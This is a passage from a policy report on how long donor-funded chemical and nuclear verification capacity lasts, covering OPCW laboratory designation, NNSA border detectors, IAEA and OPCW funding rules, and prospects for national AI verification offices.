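Alumni networks cost little to run and keep former officials within reach after they change jobs, but participation is hard to sustain. A week-long online meeting of former associates in December 2016 drew 54 people, which OPCW staff considered high (OPCW, 2017). The network had 424 members after that year's course, according to the OPCW, so about 13 per cent took part. The others may still have answered colleagues' questions when needed, which the attendance figure does not measure.

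The OPCW's impact surveys reach more people than that, though often not enough to estimate retention:

| Programme and period | Former participants who replied | National authorities that replied |
|---|---|---|
| Women in Chemistry, 2016–2019 | 47 of 132 (36%) | Not published |
| Laboratory skills courses, 2019–2022 | 71 of 134 (53%) | 23 of 54 (43%) |
| Chemical safety and security, 2022–2024 | Not published | Not published |

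The figures for the first survey come from the OPCW, and those for the second come from OPCW (2023). The OPCW published percentages for the third survey, annexed to the 2025 report on Article XI, but no response rate. The percentages for national authorities are all consistent with 44 replies, and with no smaller number. If there were 44 replies, fewer than a quarter of the world's national authorities answered.

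Low response rates are a particular problem when measuring turnover, because people who have left are the hardest to reach. Their old work addresses no longer work, and they have less reason to fill in a form about a former job. If 64 of the 71 people who replied about the laboratory courses were still in relevant posts, that would be 90 per cent of respondents. But the true share would be 48 per cent if all 63 non-respondents had left, and 95 per cent if they had all stayed.

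The OPCW could narrow this range without another long questionnaire. Through its existing alumni networks, it could ask each person one question a year about their current employer and duties, then call the national authority about anyone who did not answer. This would give a measured turnover rate to replace the one assumed in the model. It would also show where people went, which a government needs to know before it chooses between higher pay, a longer posting and a second trained official.

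## Where capacity lasted, and why

Two programmes offer the strongest evidence that capacity built with donor money can last. In one, the OPCW tests laboratories, and a laboratory that keeps passing has coped with staff turnover, even if nobody has tracked its chemists. This evidence looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. In the other, American auditors found border police using donated radiation detectors to catch smugglers.

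### How a laboratory earns and keeps designation

According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state may seek designation to analyse inspectors' samples, and most begin with an easier competency test. The OPCW designates laboratories separately for environmental and biomedical samples.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets three conditions for designation. A laboratory must be accredited to the international standard for testing laboratories, have entered at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and have scored either three As or two As and a B in its last three.

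The OPCW holds two of these tests a year. One experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the participants' reports. In both of the latest tests, participants had to identify seven chemicals. They earned an A for all seven, a B for six, a C for four or five and a D for fewer. A laboratory that reports a chemical not in the samples gets an F. A scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, explained in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that participants have 15 days from opening the samples to report the result.

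With some exceptions, a designated laboratory must take a test at least once every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW may suspend or withdraw its designation. If the OPCW does either, it stops sending the laboratory samples from inspections. A laboratory therefore cannot keep its designation for long without paying for chemists, instruments and practice.

Some countries maintain this capacity for decades. Porton Down has held its OPCW designation for 25 years. In March 2026 the OPCW listed 29 designated laboratories, four of them suspended, in 24 states. Most of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research bodies, which have their own reasons for wanting to detect chemical weapons.

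### Algeria gained designation and lost it

The OPCW's twinning programme, which the EU co-funds, pairs a laboratory that wants to improve with a more experienced one, preferably one already designated. The partners verify what the learner can do, list the gaps and agree on a plan. The mentor then provides training and advice.

The Algerian police laboratory mentioned earlier, a forensic institute of the gendarmerie, became the programme's main success. Diplomat Magazine reported that it signed twinning agreements with its German partner in May 2023. It earned designation less than 11 months later, on 4 April 2024. According to the Algerian broadcaster AL24 News, it won that year's OPCW–The Hague prize.

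The institute moved so fast partly because it was already a capable laboratory. In July 2021, the OPCW ran a course with it for African experts on detecting and sampling chemical agents (OPCW 2021). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Algeria*, an archived post about an earlier American mentoring project, reports that the institute had won accreditation in 12 forensic disciplines, including toxicology and seized drugs.

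The designation rules suggest it was also passing OPCW tests before the twinning began. The OPCW usually runs one test from April to August and another from October to March, so three in a row take about 18 months. If earlier tests followed this calendar, the first of Algeria's three passes came in a test that started around October 2022, seven months before the signing. The Germans may have helped informally before then, but the agreement itself cannot explain that first pass.

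The last German training session took place in January 2025. The next test ran from April to August, and the OPCW (2025) gave the Algerian laboratory an F. The laboratory had correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, as many as the laboratories that earned a B, but had also reported one that the evaluators classed as a false positive. It did not enter the following test, and by March 2026 it was no longer on the list of designated laboratories. The F is probably the reason, although the list does not include one.

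That test was unusually hard, and only two of the 17 regular participants earned an A. Designated laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania each got a C, and they are probably the four that the OPCW later listed as suspended. The Algerian laboratory identified more of the chemicals than any of these four. Its chemists could evidently still do most of the work, but the laboratory failed to catch a wrong identification before reporting it. The OPCW has good reason to be strict about this error, because a false positive in a real investigation could support a false accusation against a country.

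The capacity the OPCW needed, a laboratory to which it could send samples, lasted less than two years, although one mistake does not show that the German training had worn off. According to a 1998 OPCW text, a laboratory may regain a withdrawn designation by showing that it meets the criteria again. With an F on its record, this laboratory would need three new passes in a row, which would take about 18 months.

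### What happened to the other assisted laboratories

The older, British-funded laboratory project began in 2019. The OPCW (2024) described its goal as establishing a designated laboratory in Africa. Two weeks after that description was published, Algeria reached the goal through the German partnership instead.

The British project had expanded to Latin America by its sixth phase, which ended in March 2025 and helped laboratories in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Designated laboratories in Finland and Spain sent these laboratories practice samples, assessed their answers and discussed the mistakes with them online. Spanish experts visited Brazil and Chile and trained staff on the laboratories' own instruments, which avoids teaching people to use a machine their laboratory does not have. Most courses abroad took two people from each laboratory.

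The table shows how these four laboratories and the three with active twinning projects did in the two most recent tests. The Kenyan and Nigerian participants are assumed to be the laboratories in the British project. The later results come from the OPCW (2026).

| Laboratory | Mentor's country | April–August 2025 | October 2025–March 2026 | Designated in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie | Germany | F (6 of 7, one false positive) | Did not enter | No longer |
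| South Africa, Protechnik | Netherlands | Withdrew | B (6 of 7) | No |
| Morocco, scientific police | United States | Did not enter | Unrated trial (7 of 7) | No |
| Brazil, navy | Spain | C (4 of 7) | B (6 of 7) | No |
| Chile, investigative police | Spain | Did not enter | Did not enter | No |
| Kenya, Government Chemist | Finland | Did not enter | Unrated trial (3 of 7) | No |
| Nigeria, food and drug agency | Finland | C (5 of 7) | B (6 of 7) | No |

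Of these seven laboratories, one gained designation and none held it in March 2026. This is not the programmes' overall success rate, because the OPCW does not appear to publish a running total of the laboratories it has assisted, and some laboratories designated today may once have had help. Morocco's scientific police laboratory had also been in its project for little more than a year when it identified all seven chemicals.

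The Brazilian navy's laboratory and Nigeria's both rose from a C to a B, but the second test seems to have been easier, since 12 of its 25 regular participants earned an A. Two Indian laboratories, one Japanese and one Romanian improved by the same amount, though the OPCW does not list them as assisted. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the British project worked.

Designation can also take years under these rules. Brazil's navy and Nigeria each had a B in March 2026, so both needed an A in each of the next two tests. Neither could be designated before about spring 2027, eight years after the project began.

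Other donors have chosen different targets. Spain is paying for a five-year project to build a network of laboratories in Spanish-speaking countries, starting with the easier competency test. Germany and the EU paid for a December 2024 course in Poland that taught staff from seven African countries to maintain and repair laboratory equipment, which could reduce one of the recurrent costs that donors often leave recipients to pay. Germany also plans to fund Brazil's army laboratory, which is designated, to mentor a Moroccan gendarmerie laboratory.

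### Border detectors that led to convictions

There is better evidence that recipients used what the radiation detection programme gave them. A 2016 GAO review covered all the detectors that the American agency NNSA had provided, at land borders and airports as well as ports. The auditors visited 19 sites in Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Georgia, where officers credited American equipment and training with seizures.

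In one of the three countries, which GAO does not name, officers counted 21 cases of nuclear or radioactive smuggling in ten years, with more than 50 convictions. They credited American equipment and training for the detection of many of the cases, but not all. One seizure involved weapons-grade uranium. In others, officers found strontium-90 with a detector carried in a backpack and iridium-192 with detectors mounted in vans.

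In another case, fixed monitors helped without sounding an alarm. Two smugglers carrying caesium-137, which could be used in a dirty bomb, avoided a border crossing that had monitors and took a harder route. Officers caught them entering the country illegally and used American equipment to find the caesium.

Officers in a second country reported 15 cases since 2009. They found caesium-137 in scrap metal at a seaport, and said this prevented a serious contamination problem. In a third case, officers stopped a lorry carrying radium-226 as it was leaving the country. The lorry had entered through a crossing with no detectors on either side, and both governments then agreed to have some installed.

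Convictions are stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey, because a court has to accept that a crime took place. But they do not show how many of the cases the police would have made without the detectors, and they do not necessarily show that the capacity lasted. Georgia took over all its sites in 2012, but Azerbaijan and Bulgaria were still due to take over some of theirs in 2016 or 2017. If the country with 21 cases was not Georgia, it made at least some of them while the United States was still paying.

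### How many countries took over the costs

GAO's review also contains the results missing from its follow-up notes on the ports. By September 2015, NNSA had put detectors at 575 sites, and host countries were paying to maintain them at 453, or 79 per cent. They were doing so at 35 of the 45 ports from the former Megaports Initiative. This is a much better result than the 2012 audit gave reason to expect.

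NNSA had also tightened its criteria for handover. A country needed certified instructors, a system for managing spare parts, and a formal process for funding the equipment. After handover, NNSA kept some contact and used a scoring tool to assess whether the country's abilities were still developing.

Russia makes the 79 per cent hard to interpret. It had about 45 per cent of the sites, and nobody in the American programme knew their condition after Russia ended the cooperation in 2014. The host-funded total must include Russian sites, because hosts were paying for more land-border and airport sites than existed outside Russia. If all the Russian sites were counted as host-funded, the share for the other countries would be roughly 60 per cent. Nor does paying for maintenance mean that a host uses the equipment. Panama had officially taken over its detectors by 2014, but its customs service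 had been scanning very few containers.

Staff at the American national laboratories told GAO that some countries were unlikely ever to take over all the costs. NNSA kept postponing the date for completing handover, from 2017 in its 2013 budget request to 2023 in its request three years later. In response, NNSA made an explicit exception to its usual support period of three to five years. Under a February 2017 plan described in GAO's follow-up note, NNSA can keep buying spare parts for a country that faces a high smuggling threat and is committed to using the detectors well, but lacks the money to sustain them.

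The exception is sensible, because a few spare parts cost far less than letting a working system fail. However, a country supported this way has working capacity that still depends on a donor, so a simple count of successful handovers would leave it out.

### Four features of the successful cases

Four features might explain why capacity lasts: the country uses it for its own purposes, an outsider tests it repeatedly, the host shares the costs, and the donor stays involved for a long time. The table below compares the cases on each feature.

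| Case | Use at home | Repeated outside test | Costs paid by host | Donor support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian laboratory | Police forensics | OPCW tests | Not published | May 2023 to January 2025 | Designated for less than two years |
| Four British-funded laboratories | Defence, policing, public health | OPCW tests, though some did not enter | Not published | Project running since 2019 | None designated by March 2026 |
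| Detectors in Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Georgia | Smuggling cases, contaminated scrap | Checks by the donor | All sites in Georgia, some elsewhere | About ten years or more | Repeated seizures |
| Dutch port monitors | Scanning imports and exports | None published | Most of the monitors | 3.5 years | Host expanded the system |

All the cases involve some domestic use, including those without a lasting result, so domestic use is not enough by itself. How closely the domestic work matches the treaty work may matter more. A border officer does the same job whether it serves their own country's purposes or America's. A forensic chemist who analyses drugs uses many of the instruments needed for treaty work, but seldom needs to find thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas that appeared in both recent OPCW tests.

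Repeated testing reveals decline, as it did in Algeria. It also pushes laboratories to correct their mistakes, because those that make errors must explain the cause and the remedy before they can take the test again. The border programme had no equally independent test. NNSA staff visited sites and analysed detector data, but they were assessing their own programme.

The effect of sharing costs is hard to separate from the effect of wealth, as the Dutch case shows. The spare-parts exception could provide a better test because it supports countries that are committed but poor. If their detectors stay in use as often as those in richer countries, commitment probably matters more than money. NNSA does not appear to have published this comparison.

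The length of donor support is also a misleading measure of its effect, because donors stay longest where progress is slow and can leave early when a partner was nearly ready at the start. Algeria achieved designation quickly with short support, while the laboratories in the British project had much longer support and did not achieve it. This difference does not show that long support does harm.

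### Did donors choose partners that were already able?

Algeria had been accredited earlier and had probably passed its tests, which suggests that prior ability explains much of its success. NNSA's method for allocating mobile detectors favoured able partners. Risk counted for 60 per cent of a country's score, and the other 40 per cent reflected partnership and capacity, including how reliably the police enforced the law and how good the transport network was.

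GAO's choice of countries adds a further bias. It excluded countries where spending was low, travel was difficult or security was poor, which left 14. Of these, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Bulgaria received the most American funding, in that order. GAO had good reasons to go where there was most to inspect, and it warns that its findings do not apply to all 59 partners. But because the seizures show what the programme could achieve in favourable conditions, they cannot tell us what an average partner achieved.

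Even these countries had the problems described in the previous section. In one, the auditors interviewed the head of the agency that worked with NNSA and learned the next day that he had been replaced. His successor knew little about the programme at first but supported it after meeting several NNSA officials. In another, a government reorganisation delayed the handover of 15 sites by at least a year. The working relationships survived partly because the donor was still there to rebuild them.

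Donors can have good reason to choose able partners. If the OPCW needs a laboratory in a particular region, helping one that is already close to the standard is probably the cheapest way to get it, and even a capable laboratory may need help to meet the standard. The bias becomes a problem when donors use such cases to predict results in countries with no accredited laboratory or reliable border police.

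The OPCW rates many laboratories before, during and after they receive assistance, so it could test how much the assistance adds by comparing them with unassisted laboratories that started from similar ratings. The 2025 and 2026 ratings show no sign so far that assisted laboratories improved faster, but seven laboratories and two tests are too few for a firm answer.

### Six phases of British funding

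The renewals of the British project alone do not show whether its laboratories are progressing or merely dependent on it. The sixth phase ended on 31 March 2025, just before the first of the two tests in the table, so the results give an early indication of which is true.

Brazil's navy and Nigeria entered both tests and did better in the second, which ended a year after the sixth phase of funding closed. This is some evidence that their capacity did not collapse immediately, though the evidence is weaker if a seventh phase had begun by then. Kenya entered only as a trial participant and correctly identified three chemicals. Chile entered neither test, even though two Chilean chemists had trained in Madrid in March 2025. The six phases show that the donor kept funding the Kenyan and Chilean laboratories, but they are not evidence that those laboratories gained durable capacity.

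A laboratory funded in six phases over about six years also has less certainty than one with a six-year commitment. Because it has to wait for each renewal, it cannot safely promise a chemist a job or sign a long service contract for an instrument. Spain's five-year project gives its partners more certainty, but its membership still changed early on. Colombia's customs laboratory attended the first workshop in October 2024, but by the training exercise in March 2025 it had dropped out and a Guatemalan laboratory had joined.

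A laboratory would still need money after designation, because it has to take tests every year to keep its status. The German project in Algeria closed nine months after designation, and the laboratory failed the next test to begin. The timing may be a coincidence. British officials will also have to decide whether to keep funding the work if Brazil's navy or Nigeria earns designation.

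## Funding rules that reduce dependence on donors

The IAEA refuses to pay its nuclear inspectors from voluntary contributions. This protects them from the uncertainty of repeated renewals, which troubled the British-funded laboratories. Other arrangements include longer pledges, common funds, a contribution target for each member, and charges on the states or companies concerned. Some of these make the money more reliable and others reduce a donor's say over its use, but few do both.

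### Why donors may not pay inspectors

The IAEA's safeguards use inspections, measurements and analysis to check civilian nuclear material. In 2024, GAO reported that the agency funds field inspections and inspectors' salaries "exclusively out of the regular budget". IAEA officials said the agency cannot rely on voluntary contributions for core functions because they are not guaranteed.

In 2022 the United States paid 25 per cent of the regular budget (USD 105 million of USD 417.9 million) but 76 per cent of the voluntary cash (USD 89.8 million of USD 118.5 million). If inspectors had depended on voluntary cash, which the rule guards against, a single government could have withdrawn three-quarters of it. A state under suspicion could also have dismissed the inspectors as agents of that government, although the officials gave only reliability as their reason for the rule.

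Donors can still pay for other parts of safeguards. In 2022 they gave the programme USD 27.4 million in cash, about 15 per cent of its total. Voluntary cash paid for 35 experts and 24 junior officers on temporary posts, whose work included analysing nuclear fuel cycles and evaluating data. The rule therefore stops donors from funding the people who collect evidence in the field, but they can still fund some of the people who interpret it.

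The IAEA limits donors' influence over this work by setting its own priorities every two years and then sending governments specific requests. GAO counted 410 requests in 2022, of which the United States had accepted 105 and China three. However, the agency considers each government's interests when deciding whom to ask, so a need that interests no donor may go unmet.

The rule's main drawback is that the regular budget limits the number of inspectors. Under a policy of zero real growth, that budget generally rises only to compensate for inflation. For 2022 and 2023, members allowed for price rises of 1.7 per cent a year. Between July 2021 and October 2022, the budget lost 11 per cent of its purchasing power. The Director General asked members to raise the 2023 allowance to 9.9 per cent, and they agreed to 4.9 per cent. The five-percentage-point difference equals about USD 8 million of the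 safeguards programme's 2022 allocation of USD 160.6 million.

A donor willing to fill that gap would have had to persuade the other members to approve a larger budget, which would have raised everyone's dues, because it could not hire inspectors itself. Meanwhile, demand was growing, with 58 power reactors under construction worldwide at the end of 2022.

The rule also covers only part of the agency's staff. In 2024, revenue from assessed contributions rose by 2 per cent while voluntary cash fell by 11.4 per cent, according to the IAEA's accounts. Yet staff costs rose by 14.6 per cent that year, partly because more posts depended on voluntary money.

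### Money in reserve and priorities without funds

The IAEA pays very differently for nuclear security, its work to protect material from theft and sabotage. Holgate (2025), a former American ambassador to the agency, writes in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that voluntary contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund pay for "the bulk" of this work.

The fund's income is uneven. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025*, the budget allotted from it was EUR 28 million in 2019, EUR 94 million in 2020, EUR 20 million in 2022 and EUR 28 million in 2024. Spending was much steadier. Judging by the review's figures, it rose each year from about EUR 15 million in 2020, when the pandemic stopped many events, to EUR 33 million in 2024. The IAEA could keep spending steady because it carried money over between years. At the end of 2024 it still had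 EUR 67 million in reserve, enough for about two years at the 2024 rate.

Donors earmarked most of this money for specific activities. Only EUR 3.9 million of the contributions in 2024, or 9 per cent, was free of earmarks, up from EUR 2 million, or 8 per cent, in 2023. These percentages imply that total contributions rose from roughly EUR 25 million to EUR 43 million. Earmarks also create paperwork. In 2024, the agency wrote 164 individual reports to meet donors' requirements.

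In January 2025, the IAEA still had unfunded nuclear security projects that its members had identified as priorities. It had presented all of them to donors and had money in reserve, but it said that donors' conditions prevented it from using existing contributions for them. This is the clearest evidence so far that earmarking leaves needs unmet, although some of the reserve was already committed to work in 2025 and the IAEA has an interest in asking for fewer restrictions. The OPCW's accounts contain no comparable case.

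A donor's stated purpose can be very specific. Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a grant to the Nuclear Security Fund whose expected outcomes included "constrained ability for Iran to develop nuclear weapons" and information on Iran for the Director General's reports to the agency's board. Many governments share these aims, but such a grant does nothing for a country that needs locks for its hospital radiation sources.

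Holgate warned in June 2025 that the fund's resources and its group of donors were shrinking. By the IAEA's count, however, the number of donors rose from 35 to 38 in 2024. Sixteen of the 38 were non-governmental, and such donors have mostly just paid for exhibition space at conferences. But the number of governmental donors, including the EU, also rose, from 17 to 22. The number of donors is a poor measure of how far the fund depends on each of them, because contributions have ranged from a few thousand euros to more than EUR 11 million, according to the IAEA's *Contributions*.

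These figures also predate the American cuts of 2025, which Holgate had in mind. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that a significant shortfall remained in some nuclear security subprogrammes and called on other donors to give more.

### Frozen budgets and unpaid dues

Members are legally obliged to pay assessed contributions, but the money may still be too little or arrive late. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) traces the IAEA's shortage to the Geneva Group, large Western contributors that have consulted on holding down budgets since the 1960s. In the 1980s the group began pressing for zero real growth in budgets across the UN system, and it later moved to zero nominal growth, which makes no allowance for inflation.

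Some of the same governments then made voluntary payments for the programmes they considered vital. A freeze therefore saves money but also moves decisions from the full membership, which approves the regular budget, to the few governments that can afford extra contributions. The IAEA's plans for 2025 included an operational regular budget of EUR 435.8 million and another EUR 160.8 million of work that it could do only if donors paid for it.

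The OPCW's 2024 budget increase followed more than a decade of lost purchasing power. In its 2024 accounts, the OPCW still described members' failure to pay as a significant risk, even though it had rebuilt its Working Capital Fund, a reserve to cover late payments.

By late 2026 that risk had become a crisis. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its EUR 83 million budget (about EUR 21 million), largely because the United States had not paid. The American share of the budget, 22 per cent, would be about EUR 18 million. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, called the situation "precarious", and the OPCW may have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. Its capacity-building is also at risk, because the regular budget pays nearly all the staff who organise courses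 and visits.

The IAEA has the same problem on a larger scale. The United States and China are together responsible for 45 per cent of its annual budget, and Carlson and Tilemann write that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. At one point in 2026, the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid, according to an EU statement to the board. In another statement, the EU put unpaid dues at EUR 124.2 million, nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented.

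Late dues can threaten even the salaries that the IAEA keeps independent of donors. During what appears to have been an earlier shortage, Director General Rafael Grossi said he did not know whether he could pay salaries in a month's time (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

The only penalty for late payment is that a member more than two years in arrears loses its vote in the IAEA's governing bodies. Carlson and Tilemann think this has so far deterred long defaults. But a government can pay many months late without penalty, while the agency has to postpone or cancel work. Carlson and Tilemann describe the delays by the two largest payers as "bullying behaviour" that could unduly influence the agency's priorities.

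However, withholding dues is a crude way to steer an organisation because it also harms work the payer values. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department had identified the two agencies concerned as directly advancing American national security.

EU governments support a proposal to increase the IAEA's reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one-twelfth of the regular budget. Based on the 2025 budget, that would be about EUR 36 million, less than a third of the EUR 124.2 million outstanding. The larger reserve could cover the shortfall if a large member paid a few months late, but not if it stopped paying.

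The wider UN is similarly exposed. According to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026), the United States and China account for 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Most scales of assessment reflect members' ability to pay, which is fair to poorer states but makes budgets depend heavily on the richest ones.

### Longer pledges, common funds and targets

A multi-year pledge lets an organisation hire staff and sign service contracts for more than one budget year. The EU has pledged EUR 7.2 million to the IAEA's nuclear security work for 2024–2027, following a three-year grant. The donor gives up some freedom to respond to new events, and the recipient still faces an end date. The EU has renewed its support repeatedly, contributing nearly EUR 67 million since 2003, but each grant has required a new decision.

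Donors can also pay into a common fund without earmarks and let the members or the secretariat decide how to use it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) funds part of its training this way, through its Global Trust Fund. This limits a donor's influence over individual projects but does not guarantee how much money the fund receives. *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025* (ABS News Service, 2026) states that the number of officials trained through WTO assistance fell by 31 per cent in 2025. The WTO reported that budget constraints made it difficult to maintain a high level of assistance.

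Many donors insist on choosing which projects they fund, but they may agree to share the cost with others. In 2024, 49 per cent of the IAEA's nuclear security events had several sources of funding, up from 31 per cent in 2023. If one source drops out of such an event, the agency has to replace only part of the money, but the event may have to meet separate conditions for each sponsor.

The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, which helps states use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and other fields, is between a voluntary fund and an assessed budget. Members agree on a target each year, and each has an indicative share. They do not have to pay, but everyone can see who has. The target for 2024 was EUR 96 million. The IAEA reported that 111 of its 177 members paid their full share or more, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing, and that the fund still reached 95 per cent of its target. So the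 50 that paid nothing must have had small shares, unless others paid well above theirs.

That is a good result for a voluntary system, and in 2024 the target may have worked better than the legal duty to pay dues does now. It also spreads the cost among far more governments than the Nuclear Security Fund does. But the money is hard to plan around. The members set a target of EUR 98 million for 2025 in the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024), and only 33 of them had pledged anything by mid-September 2024, according to the IAEA's *Report on Contributions Pledged to the Technical Cooperation Fund for 2025* (2024). A target also depends on the largest members' goodwill, because the others would have no legal claim against a member that paid nothing.

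### Charging recipients and industry

Under cost sharing, the recipient pays part of the bill from the start. The IAEA, for example, invoices states for "national participation costs" towards their own technical cooperation projects. Even a small charge means that somebody has to put the project in the national budget, which is the step most often missing at handover. But a charge high enough to test a government's commitment may exclude the poorest states. Cost sharing may also merely identify governments that were already committed, as at Megaports.

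Fees on the regulated industry can remove the need for donors. A national office might charge companies for licences, inspections or import permits and use the income to cover its costs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from reactor operators and other licence holders. Fees work much better in a country with a large industry. An office that costs 1 million a year could charge 200 plants 5,000 each, but with five plants it would need 200,000 from each. It could also charge importers, though high fees might encourage them to avoid declaring their goods.

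Fees also create a new dependence, on the companies that pay them. If one company provides 40 per cent of an office's income, officials may hesitate to suspend that company's licence. It is safer to set the fee by law, pay it into the national treasury and guarantee the office's budget separately, although the finance ministry may then be tempted to keep the money for other purposes.

The CWC applies a similar principle to governments. Under Articles IV and V, a state that has chemical weapons or weapons factories to destroy reimburses the OPCW for verifying their destruction. This ties the charge to the verification work, but the OPCW reports that some states have paid these invoices late or not at all, as they have with their ordinary dues.

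### One office under three arrangements

A simple example shows how exposed an office would be under three of these arrangements. Suppose that it costs 1 million a year and that outside money covers everything:

- Under a grant, one donor pays the full cost for three years.
- Under a pooled fund, five donors each pay 200,000 a year.
- Under an assessed budget, an international organisation pays for the office from its members' dues, and the largest member owes 22 per cent, as the United States does at the OPCW.

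The table shows what happens if the largest payer stops paying and nobody has yet replaced its money. We assume that the organisation cuts what it gives the office by the same percentage as its own income falls.

| | Three-year grant | Pooled fund | Assessed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income left | 0 | 800,000 | 780,000 |
| Increase the other payers would need to make | No other payers | 25% | 28% |
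| Time a reserve of one month's budget would cover the gap | 1 month | 5 months | 4.5 months |
| Claim on the missing money | Only during the three years, if the grant is binding | Only if the pledge is binding | Yes, if the payer remains a member |

In the first year, the assessed budget does slightly worse than the pooled fund, because the result then depends on the size of the largest share. Its advantages come later, because a member that withholds its dues still owes them, and if it leaves the organisation, the others can divide its share among themselves. But they must agree to pay more, and governments that insist on frozen budgets may refuse.

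An office that loses about a fifth of its income can lose most of its budget for everything other than salaries. If its income is 1,000,000 and salaries take 700,000, it has 300,000 for other expenses. If its income falls to 780,000, it has only 80,000 for calibration, spare parts and travel unless it dismisses staff.

Pooling money from several donors makes an office less likely to lose all its funding, but does not increase its expected income. Suppose that donors pledge a total of 1 million a year, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The expected income is 900,000 with one donor or with five. With five independent donors, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will leave (1 − 0.9⁵), but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all of them will. The office is therefore more likely to face a cut, but it might survive one. Pooling gives less protection if donors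 tend to leave together, for example when several governments reduce foreign aid at the same time.

A frozen budget can do as much damage as a departing donor, even though no government announces a cut. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the office still receives 1 million, after nine years its income will buy only what 766,000 buys today. That is less than the 780,000 it would have left if the 22 per cent payer stopped paying now.

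Cost sharing could make the three-year grant safer. Suppose the recipient pays 20 per cent of the cost in the first year and 20 percentage points more each year, until it pays everything in the fifth. The recipient's finance ministry then has to find an extra 200,000 each year, instead of the whole million in year four as under the original grant. Over the five years, the donor spends 2 million instead of 3 million and the recipient pays 3 million instead of 2 million, so this works only if the recipient can afford to start paying in the first year.

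### Reliable money can still come with a donor's priorities

A funding rule can make assistance more durable without limiting donors' control over it. A ten-year pledge for detectors at a single port would give customs officers there secure jobs, but the donor would still have chosen the port and the equipment. Members of a fund without earmarks can set its priorities, but the fund may have no money to spend.

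| Arrangement | Does it make money more reliable? | Does it limit donor steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Core salaries from assessed dues only | Yes, if members pay on time | Yes |
| Multi-year earmarked pledge | Yes, until it ends | No |
| Common fund without earmarks | Only if no donor dominates it | Yes, unless a large donor threatens to leave |
| Indicative targets | Partly | Yes, for money paid into the common fund |
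| Rising share paid by the recipient | Yes, if the recipient can afford it | Increasingly, as the donor's share falls |
| Fees on industry | Yes, if the industry is large enough | Yes, but companies may gain influence |

An organisation could limit the share of its funding that any one donor may provide. This would both reduce the damage if a donor left and weaken any threat to leave, but it could be very expensive. If the IAEA had limited each donor to 25 per cent of its voluntary cash in 2022, and the other donors had given no more than they did, it could have accepted less than USD 10 million from the United States and would have had to refuse about USD 80 million.

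The salary rule is a cheaper compromise because it applies only to the work that an organisation most needs to keep and to protect from donor control. The IAEA can still accept a large gift for a laboratory or a training course. A national office could divide its costs in the same way, using its own budget for its legal officer, inspectors and basic maintenance, and donors' money for extra courses and new equipment. If the donors left, the office would develop more slowly but could still do its job.

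## How long donor-built AI verification capacity would last

No international agreement in force in December 2026 requires states to verify AI activity on their territory, so no national AI verification office has a history that could show how long such capacity lasts after a donor leaves. Any estimate has to draw on the chemical and nuclear programmes. An AI office would probably share their problems with staff, equipment and use, and the staff and equipment problems could be worse. It might also have advantages that a customs laboratory lacks, though most of these are untested.

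### Declarations without a duty to verify

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is open to any country. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the EU.

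Governments have mentioned verification mainly in political statements. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers, including Kenya's president, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could enable verification, and wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They called for immediate results in verification, but their commitments concern testing models, assigning responsibility and sharing information about incidents. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed either text.

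A body for AI capacity-building is forming before any duty to verify. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and ten African states, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July. By November it had 38 founding members, and China, which proposed it, became the first to approve the agreement. China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in developing countries, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

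AI verification capacity would be easier to lose if it were built before states had a legal duty to maintain it. A state has a CWC national authority because Article VII requires one, and a good implementing law lets officials demand figures from chemical companies. An AI office without such a law would depend on companies' goodwill, and a finance ministry could close it to save money without breaking a treaty. The OPCW already relies on AI companies' goodwill in its own field. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the OPCW consults these companies about the risk that their tools could help people design chemical weapons, but cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its internal tests for review.

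### What a national office would do

If an AI agreement followed the CWC's model, a national office would register large data centres and the chips in them, check the computing power that operators declare, and escort foreign inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on computing use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that companies file a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, much as nuclear facilities list their nuclear material for the IAEA.

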